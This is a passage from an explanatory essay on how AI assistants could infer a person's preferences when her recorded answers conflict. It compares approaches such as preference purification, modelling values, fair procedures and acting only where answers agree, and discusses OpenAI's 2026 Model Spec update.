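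Other cases offer no such standard. In an experiment they describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and the median student valued the mug at $3.12. Others received the mug first and named a price at which they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational, but that doesn't mean $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

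Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a flawless reasoner inside each person who already has a complete ranking of the options. On this view, ordinary psychology only gets in the reasoner's way. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They give him unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner.

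SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may find that these facts don't determine which is better overall. He still feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front, and if he has no stronger reason to choose either option, he can follow that pull without making an error in reasoning. So correcting every error in Joe's reasoning may not make his choice independent of how the food is arranged.

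The assistant can correct the voter's one plain error, her belief that she marked 25. But her argument about drivers isn't an error, and she might have thought of it without the tablet. Even if she knew exactly how the tax would affect emissions and every household's budget, she would still have to decide how much each matters.

The two recorded answers alone don't show which one was a mistake. They could come from a voter who supports the tax and was misled by the screen, or from one who opposes it and misread the first question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, that even preferring simpler explanations can't rule out absurd accounts of someone's behavior, such as that she is trying to get what she doesn't want. An assistant therefore needs assumptions about which mistakes people make, and it can't get them from her choices.

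Some defenders of purification think it can do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes to base it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on how a perfect reasoner would have arrived at them. This avoids the dubious psychology but doesn't help much with the voter, because consistency requires her to give up one of her answers without indicating which. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that rival methods differ mainly in whether they assume that preferences shouldn't depend on context or that the consumer is sovereign. For the voter, the first assumption means overruling at least one of her answers, and the second means accepting both.

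The objection seems right about using purification to produce an answer where she has none, but it doesn't apply to correcting a false record or a wrong belief about where the tax revenue would go.

### The reasons behind the answer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers have been wrong to aim at preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another, without giving the reason. They suggest modeling a decision in three steps: people evaluate the options by separate values such as health or fairness, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide.

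The voter's change of mind looks less mysterious when broken down this way. Suppose she gives the tax +6 for cleaner air and −5 for fairness to people who need a car, with 0 for leaving things as they are. When she marked 65, air had 60% of the weight:

0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 5 = +1.6

After she had argued for the drivers, fairness had 60%:

0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.6

Her evaluations are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. An assistant that knew this could look for a policy she would like either way, while one that had only the 65 and the 40 would have no reason to. For example, she might rate a tax that refunded part of the money to people who depend on their cars at +5 for air and +1 for fairness, which comes to 3.4 with the first weights and 2.6 with the second.

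Asking her for reasons is an unreliable way to find out what her values are, because people give fluent reasons for choices they never made. She may have cared about drivers for years, or she may have thought of them only because she had to defend a 25. The assistant could check whether she has raised the same concern unprompted, for instance when talking about bus fares or parking charges. If she has, the value is probably hers, even if she mentioned it this time to defend an answer she never gave.

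Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of its role. They point out that much of RLHF already works this way, whatever its developers call it. An annotator who judges whether a reply is harmless is applying a standard, and her own wishes have little influence on the judgment. A general assistant should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, who admits to not knowing what someone wants, accepts that some choices are hard, and helps the person make them without pretending to know which option is best.

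This is good advice about how to treat the voter, but it doesn't determine where her $200 should go. That may be intended, since a good human assistant wouldn't decide it for her either. Relying on standards may also move the problem instead of solving it, because judgments about standards depend on wording too, as the ratings of the nuclear reactor prompts suggested. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't offer a definitive list of standards and want everyone affected to negotiate them.

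### Answers formed under fair conditions

If no answer existed beforehand, the assistant could help the person form one properly and then accept it, whatever it turns out to be. The answer's authority would come from how the person reached it. A secret ballot works somewhat like this. Voters may have made up their minds in the booth, but the result still counts because the procedure was fair.

The 40 fails this standard because it rests on a deception. The 65 does only slightly better, since she may have spent a few seconds on it and considered only the air. A fairer procedure would be to tell her about the false record, show her both of her answers, give her the best arguments on each side in random order, and ask again after a few days. If she can't be reached, the 65 is the better guide, because the only thing known to have moved her away from it is a false record.

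Telling her might not be enough. Telling people about the writing assistant's bias didn't undo its influence, though people who had learned that faces were swapped showed no shift a week later. Before relying on a procedure, developers would have to test whether it undoes the effect of a false answer.

It is also hard to say in general what makes conditions fair. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, contrast rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their own judgments, with "shaping", which takes away that control by exploiting flaws in their decision-making to get them to choose something. Infante and colleagues object that this contrast brings back the inner rational agent, a person moved only by good reasons. Real people's responses to arguments depend partly on who makes them and which they hear first.

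The assistant can't avoid influencing people either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", argue that some influence is unavoidable, using the example of a cafeteria director who has to put some food at the front of the counter. The assistant likewise has to present some argument first. Random order is fair across many voters, but each voter still hears one side before the other.

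So somebody has to set the conditions, and it matters who:

- The voter could set some in advance, for example that the assistant should ignore anything she says within a day of an argument. She knows her own habits best, but she is unlikely to foresee a faulty tablet.
- The developer can enforce a minimum, such as no false records and no hidden sponsors. It may also profit from particular answers, as the platform in the headphone experiment would have.
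- Public rules make most sense where her answer affects other people. Many countries already restrict campaigning at polling places, and something similar could apply to assistants that discuss a referendum.

An answer reached under fair conditions seems the best basis for decisions that matter, mainly because people can inspect and dispute a procedure but not a hidden preference. However, two equally fair procedures could still lead the same person to different answers.

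### Acting only where the answers agree

The assistant could then keep both answers and do only what both support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can have gaps, where someone neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

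A gap differs from indifference in how it responds to a small bonus. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds $50 to the salary. Someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law will probably still be unable to after the law firm adds $50. A single score for each option can't represent this, but a range can:

| Proposal | Range of her ratings |
|---|---|
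| Better bus service | 75–90 |
| Higher gasoline tax | 40–65 |
| A new highway | 20–30 |

One proposal ranks above another if its lowest rating is higher than the other's highest. The assistant can conclude that she wants the buses more than the tax, and the tax more than the highway. It can't tell whether she supports the tax, because the range of her ratings of the tax includes the midpoint of 50.

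In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong, who led the work on riggable learning, proposed collecting similarly small pieces, which he called "partial preferences". These are the limited comparisons people make in their heads while holding everything else equal. The voter's thoughts that a tax is unfair to commuters and that it cleans the air would both count. But Armstrong wanted to combine partial preferences into a single utility function, with rules for settling conflicts, whereas an assistant that keeps the range leaves the conflicts open.

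Leaving them open becomes a bigger problem as the assistant asks more questions. Suppose she has an 80% chance of supporting the tax each time she is asked, independent of her other answers. Five answers will all agree only 33% of the time, and ten only 11% of the time. An assistant that acts only when all her answers agree would therefore act less often the more answers it collected. It could require only nine in ten to agree, but then someone has to choose that threshold.

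Opponents of the tax could also exploit the rule without persuading her. One planted answer would widen the range enough to stop the assistant from supporting the tax. The assistant would therefore need to exclude answers obtained by deception, which requires a standard of fair conditions after all.

### Trivial and irreversible decisions

The approaches differ in what they recommend for the news summary and for the $200:

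| What the assistant aims at | News summary | $200 donation |
|---|---|---|
| A stable preference | Follow the average of her answers | Wait some weeks, then ask several more times |
| Her latest improvisation | Follow her latest answer | Ask now and treat the reply as a new decision |
| Her preference without errors | Correct the record and make a guess | Give her the facts, and donate only if they settle the matter |
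| Her reasons and values | Cover both clean air and costs to drivers | Look for a campaign that serves both, or return the choice to her |
| An answer formed fairly | Use the answer she gave before the error | Go through the full procedure and follow the result |
| Only what her answers agree on | Give both sides equal space | Give to neither side |

None of this matters much for the summary. If there is a 40% chance that she will dislike the order and she needs ten seconds to change it, guessing takes up four seconds of her time on average, less than she would need to answer a question. With the same chance of sending $200 to the wrong side, the expected loss is $80, which easily justifies a few minutes of her time. Under most of the approaches, the assistant should go back to her before donating, so it doesn't need to decide first which approach is right.

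They differ when she can't be reached and the referendum is tomorrow. Keeping the money is then as irreversible as giving it, because a donation after the vote is useless. The assistant has to either do nothing or act on her first answer. Doing nothing is probably better here, since she still has her $200, but with a medical deadline it could be the most harmful option.

Small decisions can also add up. If the summary leads every morning with the campaign against the tax because she once marked 40, she will read more arguments against it and may mark 20 by the time of the vote. Each morning's choice is trivial and easy to change, but she has no reason to change it. An assistant should therefore be wary of letting someone's latest answer decide anything it repeats daily, and giving both sides equal space is safer.

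### What OpenAI says its models should aim at

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The company treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that conversations and memories should also inform the model's view of what someone wants.

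The updated Model Spec nearly addresses the voter's case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and it can raise these points, for example when someone might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

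OpenAI therefore accepts that people's considered preferences matter but doesn't want models to act on a guess about them, which largely avoids the problem of the inner rational agent. In practice, this is closest to helping people form an answer under fair conditions. OpenAI had explained earlier, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a model that raises overlooked consequences has to judge which ones are worth raising, and OpenAI's training influences that judgment. The company therefore keeps a good deal of control over the conditions in which people form an answer, even though it has given up some control over the answer itself.

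Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example is fairly easy, since most people can imagine regretting sending one. It is less clear what a model should do when someone has calmly defended two opposite views. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

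If the voter told such a model to send her $200 to the side she supports, the model would have to look up which side that is in its memory. If it found both answers, it could tell her that she had once favored the tax and ask what she thinks now. But if its memory kept only her latest answer, the 40, the model would have no reason to ask.
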